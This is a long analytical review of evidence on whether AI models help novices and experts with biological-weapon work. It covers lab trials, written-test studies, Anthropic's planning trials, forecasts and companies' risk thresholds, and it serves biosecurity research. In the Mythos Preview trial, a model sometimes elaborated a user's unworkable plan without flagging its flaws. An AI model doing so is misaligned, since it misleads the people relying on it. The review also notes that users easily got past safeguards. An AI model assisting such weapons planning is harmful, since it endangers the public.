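A lack of practical skill seriously hindered Aum, while Ivins already had the skill he would have needed. Neither case shows how much of that skill AI could give to someone who lacks it. The best direct evidence comes from a trial run by Active Site, an American research nonprofit. In the summer of 2025, Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and let half of them use AI. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, found that the people with AI were no more likely than the others to complete the main set of tasks.

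Many experts had expected a clear benefit because AI models were already doing very well on written tests. One of the trial's organisers wrote on the website of METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, that OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on written biology problems as novices with only the internet. However, written tests don't measure how well someone can handle samples in a laboratory.

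### How the trial worked

Active Site recruited adults from the Boston area who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. They were better educated than the general public, and most (81%) were undergraduates. Half studied a biological science, about a third studied another scientific or technical subject, and the rest came from the humanities and other fields. Those who took a reasoning test averaged about 115, compared with a general average of 100.

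An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average in talent and motivation, so a large difference in their results would probably be due to AI. The internet group could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but could not post questions. Active Site blocked their access to AI tools. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including two that came out during the trial. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

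The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in total. Participants worked alone on five tasks that used low-risk materials. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick what they needed from a list that included irrelevant items. They could try as many times as they liked. Three of the tasks together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The other two were measuring small volumes of liquid, as a warm-up, and measuring RNA.

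Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, whether a participant completed all three core tasks, so that they could not choose the most striking result afterwards. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced each one. The team relaxed the standard for success at producing the virus after the sessions had ended, but before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI.

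### Results

Only nine people completed the core tasks, four of the 77 with AI and five of the 76 without.

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and AI (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

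The completion rate in the AI group was 0.79 times the rate in the group without AI (a risk ratio of 0.79), or about a fifth lower. The number who finished differed by only one person, and two more completions in the AI group would have given it the higher rate.

The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks. Its clearest advantage was in growing cells, where people with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts, but the difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). It met that standard (P = 0.025) when Hong and colleagues counted only the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, of whom 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without. This is only suggestive evidence, because they did not correct for testing several tasks. With four independent comparisons, chance alone would produce at least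 one P value below 0.05 nearly a fifth of the time.

People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI had got that far. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anybody who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so an early lead carries forward. In a separate analysis that accounted for this ordering, the estimated probability that AI helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

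### What nine completions can rule out

The 95% confidence interval for the main result, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. At the lower end, AI would have cut the completion rate by three quarters. At the upper end, it would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 17%, or 13 people out of 77 instead of four. Hong and colleagues also calculated an interval for the difference between the two rates instead of their ratio, which gives a lower upper limit for the completion rate, about 13.5%. By either calculation, AI could have doubled the completion rate without the trial detecting it.

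The 6.6% is also uncertain, because it represents just five people. The true rate for novices with only the internet could plausibly be between about 3% and 14%.

The underlying problem is low statistical power, meaning the trial had a poor chance of detecting a real effect. The planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. On those assumptions, about 75 people in each group would have given a 90% chance of detecting the difference. But the tasks turned out to be much harder than the pilot work suggested. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the observed completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would take the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It would have missed a tripling of the odds more than a quarter of the time. By a standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would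 require about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many in total as took part.

The trial is therefore good evidence against the increase of more than 20 percentage points that its planners had in mind, but it does little to rule out a doubling from a low base.

To get more out of the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. In this model, AI made a novice an estimated 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper figure matches the one for the main result by coincidence.) The probability that AI helped is about 85%. The estimate for the three core tasks together is slightly lower, at 1.32. The team added this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the registered measure, although other versions of the model gave similar overall results. Across the whole trial,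 AI most likely gave a modest benefit, but the data do not rule out that it gave none.

These numbers would also matter if a victim's family sued the developer. Statistics alone would be enough to show causation only if AI had more than doubled the success rate. The developer could cite the central estimate of 1.42, which implies about a 30% chance that AI made the difference in any one successful attack. The family could cite the upper limit of 2.62, which implies a 62% chance.

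### The pilot at Los Alamos

A smaller experiment showed a clearer advantage for AI, but it's even less conclusive. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US weapons and research centre, none of whom had worked in a wet lab. All ten attempted a harmless three-day procedure with bacteria. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI finished, compared with one of the five without.

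If AI made no difference and four of the ten were going to succeed anyway, at least three of those four would still be in the AI group by chance about a quarter of the time. Experts also gave some help to anyone in either group who got stuck, so the completion rates don't measure how well people would do without expert help.

The observations of how people used the AI are more useful than the counts. In early trials, Romero-Severson and colleagues used a version of ChatGPT that could take video and sound, expecting beginners to find it easier than text. The beginners found it distracting, and it repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model largely avoided this, but its answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, points out that such a confident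 mistake can waste hours in a laboratory but would lose only a mark on a written test.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal significance tests make little sense for studies like theirs, because people vary so much and samples will always be small. They recommend recording where each person succeeds or gets stuck at every stage. The Active Site trial partly supports their view, since its step-by-step records were more informative than its nine completions. But a researcher who measures 22 steps has more chances to find a pattern that is only noise, and registering a main measure in advance guards against that. A large trial can register a main measure and also record each step, as Active Site's did.

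### Bad plans as well as unpractised hands

In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and RAND suggested that success rates at Active Site were low because the AI models had often given bad advice. The rates had at first looked like proof that AI cannot replace practical experience. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. That task begins with planning that people can do entirely at a computer, where a chatbot should be most useful.

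Of the 77 people with AI, 60 got as far as requesting materials, and the original analysis had counted 56 of them as requesting the right ones. But many of the 56 had asked for several options at once, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used a workable plan in their last attempt. The 12 people who completed the task were 41% of those 29. The original analysis had made most of the failures seem to happen at the laboratory bench, because the same 12 were only 21% of the 56.

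Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper limit on the success rate at the hands-on stage, because the 31 people with unworkable plans might have failed at the bench anyway. Suppose, generously, that a better model had given all 60 people a workable plan and that 41% of them had then succeeded. About 25 people would have completed the task, or 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the group with the internet alone. Better planning advice would then have provided a substantial benefit.

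It would have had less effect on the main result. Only 14 people in the AI group produced the harmless virus, which was a separate task with its own supplied materials. Even if everyone had assembled the DNA correctly, at most those 14 could have completed all three core tasks, unless AI had also helped more people produce the virus. That would have been 18% of the group, more than three times the actual share but still a small minority.

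The reanalysis also lacks a comparison with the internet group. Those 76 people had no chatbot, and 14 of them completed the DNA task, slightly more than in the AI group. It is hard to tell whether AI's mistakes held people back or whether beginners make the same mistakes unaided without knowing how many people in the internet group started from a workable plan. In the original trial, people with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates, which hints that beginners may make similar mistakes without AI.

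Some of the trouble may have come from how people used the models. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the fault. Yet people who used AI more, or uploaded more pictures, were not clearly more successful at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not have recognised wrong answers, which would help explain the gap between the models' test scores and their usefulness in the laboratory. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

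Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make the mistakes the team examined and handle poorly written questions much better. This weakens any argument that today's models are safe because those of mid-2025 made little difference. However, this finding concerns the quality of the advice, which somebody still has to carry out.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Scientists disagree about how much of a barrier that last part is. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term lumps together skills that are easy to learn with skills that take years. All three work at SecureBio, and Mak is also an author of the reanalysis. They rank laboratory skills by difficulty. Basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision, or weeks without it. Running a whole procedure in the right order, or recognising common failures,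 takes weeks to months. Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They accept that this kind of expert judgment is a real obstacle for novices, but argue that the simplest routes to misuse do not need it.

They argue that ordinary laboratory skill is attainable, citing the 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects that American universities awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international competition in engineering organisms each year. These figures show that many people can learn, but most of these students had teachers, working laboratories and colleagues to ask, and an attacker working in secret may have none of these.

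Other writers put more weight on the barrier, including Chan and colleagues, who describe the evidence on AI's help with laboratory tasks as mixed. Working scientists seem to have had a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

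Both sides can find support in the Active Site trial. More than half of the internet group learned to keep human cells alive and growing without a teacher or AI, although biologists often assume that such work takes a mentor. This result fits the argument of Jia and colleagues. But fewer than one in five people in either group produced the harmless virus, after up to 156 hours in a fully equipped laboratory. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that they learned some things better by watching than by reading.

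The reanalysis somewhat strengthens SecureBio's argument. If 31 of the 60 people who requested materials failed with a plan that could never have worked, then some of what looked like a lack of tacit knowledge was wrong information, which better models can correct. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan also failed. Some of them may have lacked time rather than skill, and a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks. Practical skill still looks like a substantial barrier for novices, though a lower one than the original results suggested.

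### From the trial to a real attack

The trial was in several ways easier than an attack would be. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and nobody had to hide their work. Participants did the tasks separately rather than making one product from start to finish, and Hong and colleagues simplified some of the tasks. The harmless virus is also generally considered easier to make than a virus such as influenza, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*. The fact that 5% or 7% of participants finished therefore doesn't establish that they could have built a weapon.

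The trial was harder in other ways. Participants could not study the tasks between sessions, ask another person for help or work as a team, and their only incentives were an hourly wage and a bonus for staying to the end. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, particularly because AI companies and others keep building tools that make the models more useful.

The result still changed some forecasts. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict it: 30 forecasters with strong track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median prediction was that 12% of novices would finish with the internet alone and 27% with AI. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. The survey also asked for the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028, deliberate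 or accidental, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The same group expected little change from newer models. Their median forecast was that 7% of people with AI would finish if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. They made these forecasts before the reanalysis appeared. Parry and colleagues note that AI's scores on written tests have tended to rise faster than forecasters expect.

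No published trial appears to have tested novices working in a laboratory with 2026 models, so the forecast cannot yet be checked against trial results. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw laboratory data. These tasks can test whether a model reads a failed experiment correctly, but not whether a beginner could then fix it.

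There is a similar gap for trained biologists. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum written in response to the trial, argues that help for experts matters more than help for novices. Experts already have the manual skill that most participants lacked. The benefit to experts is hard to measure because they differ so much in what they can do without AI. One commenter on the post suggests that randomly assigning about 100 experts would largely solve that problem. The organiser writing for METR also wants such studies, but expects them to be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than students, original research has no agreed standard of success, and the work could be dangerous.

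The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the organiser's estimate of $2.9 million for one well-known set of written biology tests. Finding people who can run a trial is harder than finding the money, since this one took four people more than a year. Trials are also slow compared with the pace of model releases. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out during the eight weeks of the trial. The organiser proposes running a trial about every six months to check whether the quicker written tests can be trusted, and says developers should have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed.

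That arrangement depends on being able to tighten a model's safeguards after release if a later trial finds that the model greatly helps novices. A company that runs its model on its own computers can do this, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot.

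## Written tests of novices and experts, and a forecast built on them

AI made little measurable difference to how Active Site's novices performed in a laboratory, but it helps novices do much better on written tests. In February 2026, researchers at SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that tests AI models and produces training data for them, published *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. In their study, novices with AI beat experts on several sets of hard biology questions. Other researchers have asked people to write plans for a biological attack, with and without AI, and had specialists grade the plans. Forecasters have used a written test to estimate how much AI raises the risk of an epidemic.

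### Novices with AI against experts without it

Zhang, Knight and colleagues used eight sets of questions and computer tasks related to biosecurity. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered the shorter questions over two months, alternating between the internet alone and the internet with AI. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer tasks. Most did only one, either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. Those with AI could consult several leading models from mid-2025 and compare the answers.

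Zhang and colleagues calculate that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval, 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, which compares how many right answers each group gave for every wrong one, so it somewhat overstates the gain. The share of right answers was about 5% without AI and a little over 17% with it, roughly three and a half times as high.

The AI group did better on seven of the eight sets. On the other, a long virology task, the internet group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. Everyone attempting that task had received the key scientific paper, so AI could not save them the work of finding it. The result is weak evidence because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

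Experts had answered four of the sets using the internet but no AI, and novices with AI beat them on three. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% with the internet alone and 28% with AI, while experts scored 22%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10% without AI and 41% with it, while experts scored 31%. Experts did better in molecular biology, scoring 33% against 25% for novices with AI. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and the novices may have had longer.

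The models often did even better without a human. On the molecular biology questions, the best model working alone scored 49%, about twice as much as the novices who could consult it. The main exception was a general test, Humanity's Last Exam, on which novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. But a few participants had found questions from that test posted in full online, so the novices' advantage may have come partly from searching. Most participants tried to check what the models told them, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

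The results for the shorter questions come from only ten people, and some participants in the study had experience testing AI models. Another group of novices might have gained less. Even so, a rise from 5% to 28% on the virology test is hard to dismiss, and most of the longer tasks, which other people did, also showed gains.

### What the questions leave out

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology experiments, and its questions include pictures. For each question, test-takers must choose every correct statement on a list and none of the wrong ones. Someone guessing at random would answer a four-statement question correctly one time in 16. This strict marking helps explain why experts average only 22%. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, scored 57%, and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on a slightly updated version of the test in September. Current models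 therefore far outperform the average expert on these questions, but the test has become less useful for telling strong models apart.

Its questions also leave out much of the work of solving a problem in the laboratory. Someone has already noticed that something is wrong, recorded the relevant details and listed the right answer among the options. A novice at the bench has to notice the problem and record the details unaided, then carry out the remedy by hand.

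People also tend to be too confident in their answers. When participants in Zhang and colleagues' study said they were 100% sure, those with AI were right about 45% of the time and those without it about 35%, so confidence was a slightly better guide to accuracy among people with AI.

### Early planning studies and the sceptics

Asking people for a whole plan tests more than asking them separate questions, because one bad decision can spoil everything that follows. RAND and OpenAI both published studies of this kind in January 2024. At RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest compared the attack plans of people who had AI models with those of people who had only the internet. They found no significant difference, and both groups' plans had serious flaws. The participants used public versions of the models, which often refused to help.

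OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave some of them a version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. On a ten-point accuracy scale, doctorate holders with the model scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant with so few people.

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin and colleagues reviewed the available evidence and concluded that models available at the time did not pose an immediate risk. They argued that a claim that AI raises the danger needs a sound threat model and a robust way to test it, and that much of the research was speculative or used weak methods.

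In 2024, Peppin and colleagues could reasonably doubt that a chatbot gave people much more than a search engine did, but Zhang and colleagues later found a large advantage on written tasks. The sceptics' caution about real attacks is better supported, because the main laboratory trial found no significant benefit for novices. That trial also met much of their demand for better methods. AI companies' trials of their own models are smaller and depend more on graders' opinions.

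### Trained biologists with AI

Much of the published evidence on planning comes from Anthropic, which issues a system card describing the capabilities and risks of each major model. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven leading developers and listed a trial of this kind only for Anthropic.

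The participants in that trial were novices, who received what Zhang and colleagues describe as notable help. Anthropic concluded in its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 that it could not rule out a dangerous level of uplift, and it released the model with stronger safeguards.

Later in 2025, Anthropic tested biologists with doctorates, none of them weapons specialists. Ten who used Claude Opus 4.5 to write a plan for making a known virus scored almost twice as high as 11 others who had only the internet.

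In April 2026, Anthropic published a similar trial of Claude Mythos Preview. Participants had 16 hours to write a complete plan for producing a virus that is hard to make but whose production the scientific literature already describes. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people with Mythos Preview earned 64% of the available marks on average, compared with 37% for six people with the internet alone.

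None of the plans would have worked. Those written with Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 critical failures, and the best of these had two. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would be notable. Even with a perfect plan, someone would still have had to carry out a difficult laboratory procedure.

The groups were small, and the scores did not improve steadily from one model to the next. People using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, more than the 5.6 in the earlier trial of Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 group had four days to complete their 16 hours of work, while the later groups had three, which may explain some of the difference. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five plans by itself, and these averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the plans from biologists using the same model. Like Zhang and colleagues' novices, the biologists added little to the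 model's performance on a written test.

In a separate trial, ten biologists with doctorates used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophe caused by a biological agent. Outside graders judged that no plan had both benefited greatly from the model and was likely to succeed. The model sometimes developed a participant's unworkable idea in detail without flagging its flaws. In a different exercise, specialists in virology and biological defence used the same model and produced largely feasible scenarios. That exercise is poor evidence that the model made the difference, because it had no comparison group and Anthropic accepts that such specialists can already find credible routes to catastrophe.

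Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 with five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user. None produced a plan without critical gaps. In September 2026, Anthropic asked its scientifically trained fellows to do similar work with Mythos 5.1, and graders rated their plans only marginally feasible.

The strongest sign that AI can replace scarce expertise came from a defensive exercise. Anthropic asked six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, to design a way of protecting rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. With Mythos 5, two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. The teams had 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. When Anthropic repeated the exercise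 with five teams and Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

These results are impressive, but nobody did the task without AI, so the time saved is the graders' guess. Nobody tested the plans on a plant, either. In a newer exercise, teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 to work on viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that no team's report had yet scored above three out of ten for feasibility. The graders thought the work would have taken 15 days without the model. AI can evidently save a biologist a lot of time and still leave them with a plan that would probably fail.

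Anthropic treats its recent models as having passed the lower of its two risk thresholds but not the higher, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of the higher one. But the reviewers object that the judgement may depend on fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic reported no independent check of its biological tests. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, also accepts the company's conclusion about Mythos 5.2 but doubts that its method would give advance warning of a sudden improvement, since a score of three out of ten is little guide to how soon a model might help someone reach eight.

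### Who gains first, and who is more numerous

Some people who study biosecurity argue that help for trained people matters more than help for novices, and will become dangerous sooner. A trained biologist may lack only one piece of knowledge, so AI would need to supply only that. By the time a trial shows novices succeeding, biologists may have had useful help for years, so a developer that waits for such a result would tighten its safeguards too late. The argument has some historical support, since the head of Aum's biological programme had a scientific education and the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters was an expert.

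Some experimental evidence also supports this. In OpenAI's 2024 study, the doctorate holders gained more than the students, although the difference could be due to chance. Testers of Mythos 5.1 found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward.

But several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped users most with subjects they knew least about, and the rice exercise suggests that AI can help generalists catch up with specialists. One of the experts warned that their impression could be misleading, because people are worse at spotting mistakes outside their own field.

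The main reply is that there are far more novices. Suppose that one person in a million would kill millions of people if they could. There would be 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but the expected number among 200,000 biologists with doctorates would be 0.2. Novices would then pose the greater risk unless a biologist who tried was more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice. Biologists could easily have that large an advantage while novices have almost no chance, but it becomes much less plausible if AI gives novices even a small chance.

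GovAI's model is one way to combine the two arguments. It divides people by training and estimates how many could make a virus as complex as influenza and how many of those would try. The scenario with capable AI assumes that a trial has shown that an extra ten in every 100 science graduates can make such a virus, and that AI also helps with planning the attack. The last two columns below are products of GovAI's estimates and don't account for attackers who are stopped or releases that fail to spread.

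| Group | Number of people | Could make the virus now | Could with capable AI | Expected attempts a year now | Expected attempts with capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with doctorates | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| People with a bachelor's degree in science or technology | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 0.006 | 0.13 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 0.002 | 0.04 |

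On these estimates, the biologists account for about half of expected attempts today. Once AI can coach people through laboratory work, they would account for only a tenth, and the science graduates for about 70%. The argument about experts therefore fits the present better, while the argument about numbers applies once AI has that ability. Active Site's trial found no clear sign that AI had reached that point by mid-2025.

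Whether biologists or science graduates account for more expected attempts today depends heavily on motive. GovAI assumes that a biologist who could make the virus is ten times as likely to try as a science graduate who could. If both were equally likely to try, the graduates would already account for more expected attempts. There is very little evidence on this, because hardly anyone has ever attempted such an attack.

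GovAI estimates that capable AI would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker or very small group from 0.15% to about 1%, if nobody took further precautions. Both estimates are very uncertain, with 90% ranges of 0.02% to 1.4% for the first and 0.15% to 13% for the second. Six experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower median estimates, of 0.1% and 0.6%.

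A laboratory trial with trained people would help more than further estimates. One way to handle the large differences between experts is to have each person do one task with AI and a matching task without it, with half of them using AI first. Each person's results are then compared with their own, so a mix of junior and senior scientists matters less. Zhang and colleagues used a similar design for their ten novices.

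### A forecast that depended on a test score

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 forecasters with strong track records estimated how particular AI abilities would change the risk of an epidemic. Most of the experts (78%) had a doctorate, and 59% had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test by early 2026. The 22 forecasters gave similar answers.

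Most of the experts surveyed did not expect AI to reach that score on the written test in their field until after 2030. But in April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it.

This does not mean the risk is now 1.5%. Someone asked to imagine AI reaching a score years ahead of schedule may also imagine that it has become much better at everything else, including laboratory work. The actual score came with no evidence of such broad improvement. Parry and colleagues first surveyed a different group after o3 had reached the score, and the median estimate was still 0.3%, even though their definition of a large outbreak was slightly broader.

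That later group did expect laboratory success to matter. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without. Their median estimate of the risk rose to 0.7% in that case, and to 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. The second figure is close to the earlier experts' estimate based on a written test. The later estimates are probably the better guide, because they concern a skill much closer to what an attacker would need.

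Experts in the earlier survey also estimated how much safeguards could help. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. With precautions, the estimate fell to 0.4%, close to the original 0.3%. The Forecasting Research Institute describes these precautions as keeping the most advanced models closed, making them harder to trick into giving dangerous help, and legally requiring companies that make DNA to check both customers and orders.

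The estimate assumes that the precautions work. Nearly 90% of Zhang and colleagues' participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards on models from mid-2025. Developers have strengthened some safeguards since then, but they continue to release powerful open-weight models, and American screening rules still do not bind every company that makes DNA.

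## Anthropic's reports on its own models: two risk thresholds and five blocked research projects

Anthropic uses trials like these to decide how tightly to guard each new model. Its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets two thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the policy, the lower threshold concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher threshold if it could replace the rare experts whose skills limit who can develop a new weapon.

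The thresholds also assume different attackers. The lower one covers individuals or small groups with few resources, while the higher one covers better-funded teams that may already include experts. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) describes the possible harm from a new weapon as far beyond that of COVID-19, but calls this threat very uncertain.

### What each threshold requires

When a model reaches the lower threshold, or Anthropic cannot rule out that it has, the company adds protections it calls ASL-3. Filters check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. Anthropic also vets customers who want an exemption, rewards outside researchers for finding ways past the filters, and tightens security to protect the model's files from theft. In February 2026 an older and weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, still had only basic protections, such as training to refuse harmful requests.

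The consequences of reaching the higher threshold are less definite. In February, Anthropic's summary of its measures against new weapons listed only continued checks on what its models could do, with filters as a possible next step. The version of the policy adopted that month also relies less on fixed thresholds and more on an overall judgement of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the tests of Claude Mythos Preview. This approach suits evidence that is rarely conclusive, but it makes violations of the company's own rules harder for outsiders to prove.

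OpenAI and Google have similar thresholds. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model's biological capability "High" if it could give novices meaningful help with a known threat, and "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. A High rating requires safeguards before release, and a Critical rating requires them during development too. Under Google's 2025 framework, a model reaches the threshold if it would help attackers with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale. The framework does not separate known weapons from new ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that all three companies have reported models approaching critical thresholds. But each company defines its own thresholds, so a model could reach one company's and not another's.

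### From "cannot rule it out" to "likely crossed"

Anthropic first applied the stricter protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out a dangerous level of uplift. *AI and Biological Risk* reports that in Anthropic's planning trial, people with the model scored 2.53 times as high as those without it. The precaution was sensible because an unnecessary filter mostly just blocks some answers, which is far less serious than the disaster a missing filter could contribute to.

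By April 2026 the doubt had largely gone, and Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the lower threshold. It has since treated Claude Opus 5, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached it too.

Anthropic has become less certain that its models fall below the higher threshold. In February it judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, could not yet help well-resourced attackers produce new weapons. In June it decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before. According to *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of the system card, Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold "with some uncertainty". It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz agreed.

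Anthropic reworded the higher threshold during this period. It originally covered models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under version 3.3 of the policy, a model meets the threshold only if it can substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to company documents. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but the new threshold looks harder to meet, because a model could help an expert team a great deal without being able to replace its best scientist.

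The timing of the change matters because the new wording appears in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, just 12 days before the company released Mythos 5. Whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the threshold as originally worded depends on how much of its help for well-resourced attackers applied to new weapons, which Anthropic doesn't specify in its summary. But the new wording is easier to test. The rice exercise, in which generalists with AI competed against specialists, measured something close to it.

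Since June, Anthropic has released its most capable models in two forms. Fable has strong biology filters and is available to everyone, while Mythos is the same model with fewer restrictions, offered to vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites biomedical researchers to apply for the less restricted form.

The filters inconvenience ordinary users. At the June launch, a weaker model answered questions on some risky topics in place of Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, although they activated in less than 5% of sessions on average. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but kept its restrictions on subjects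 such as virology and toxicology. That figure doesn't show how much protection the company gave up, which would be very little if nearly all the lost blocks were false alarms.

### Five projects by working scientists

Tests of what a model could do for an attacker can't show whether anyone is trying to use it that way. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models that included five cases of biological research with possible weapons uses. Anthropic believes no private company had published this kind of evidence before.

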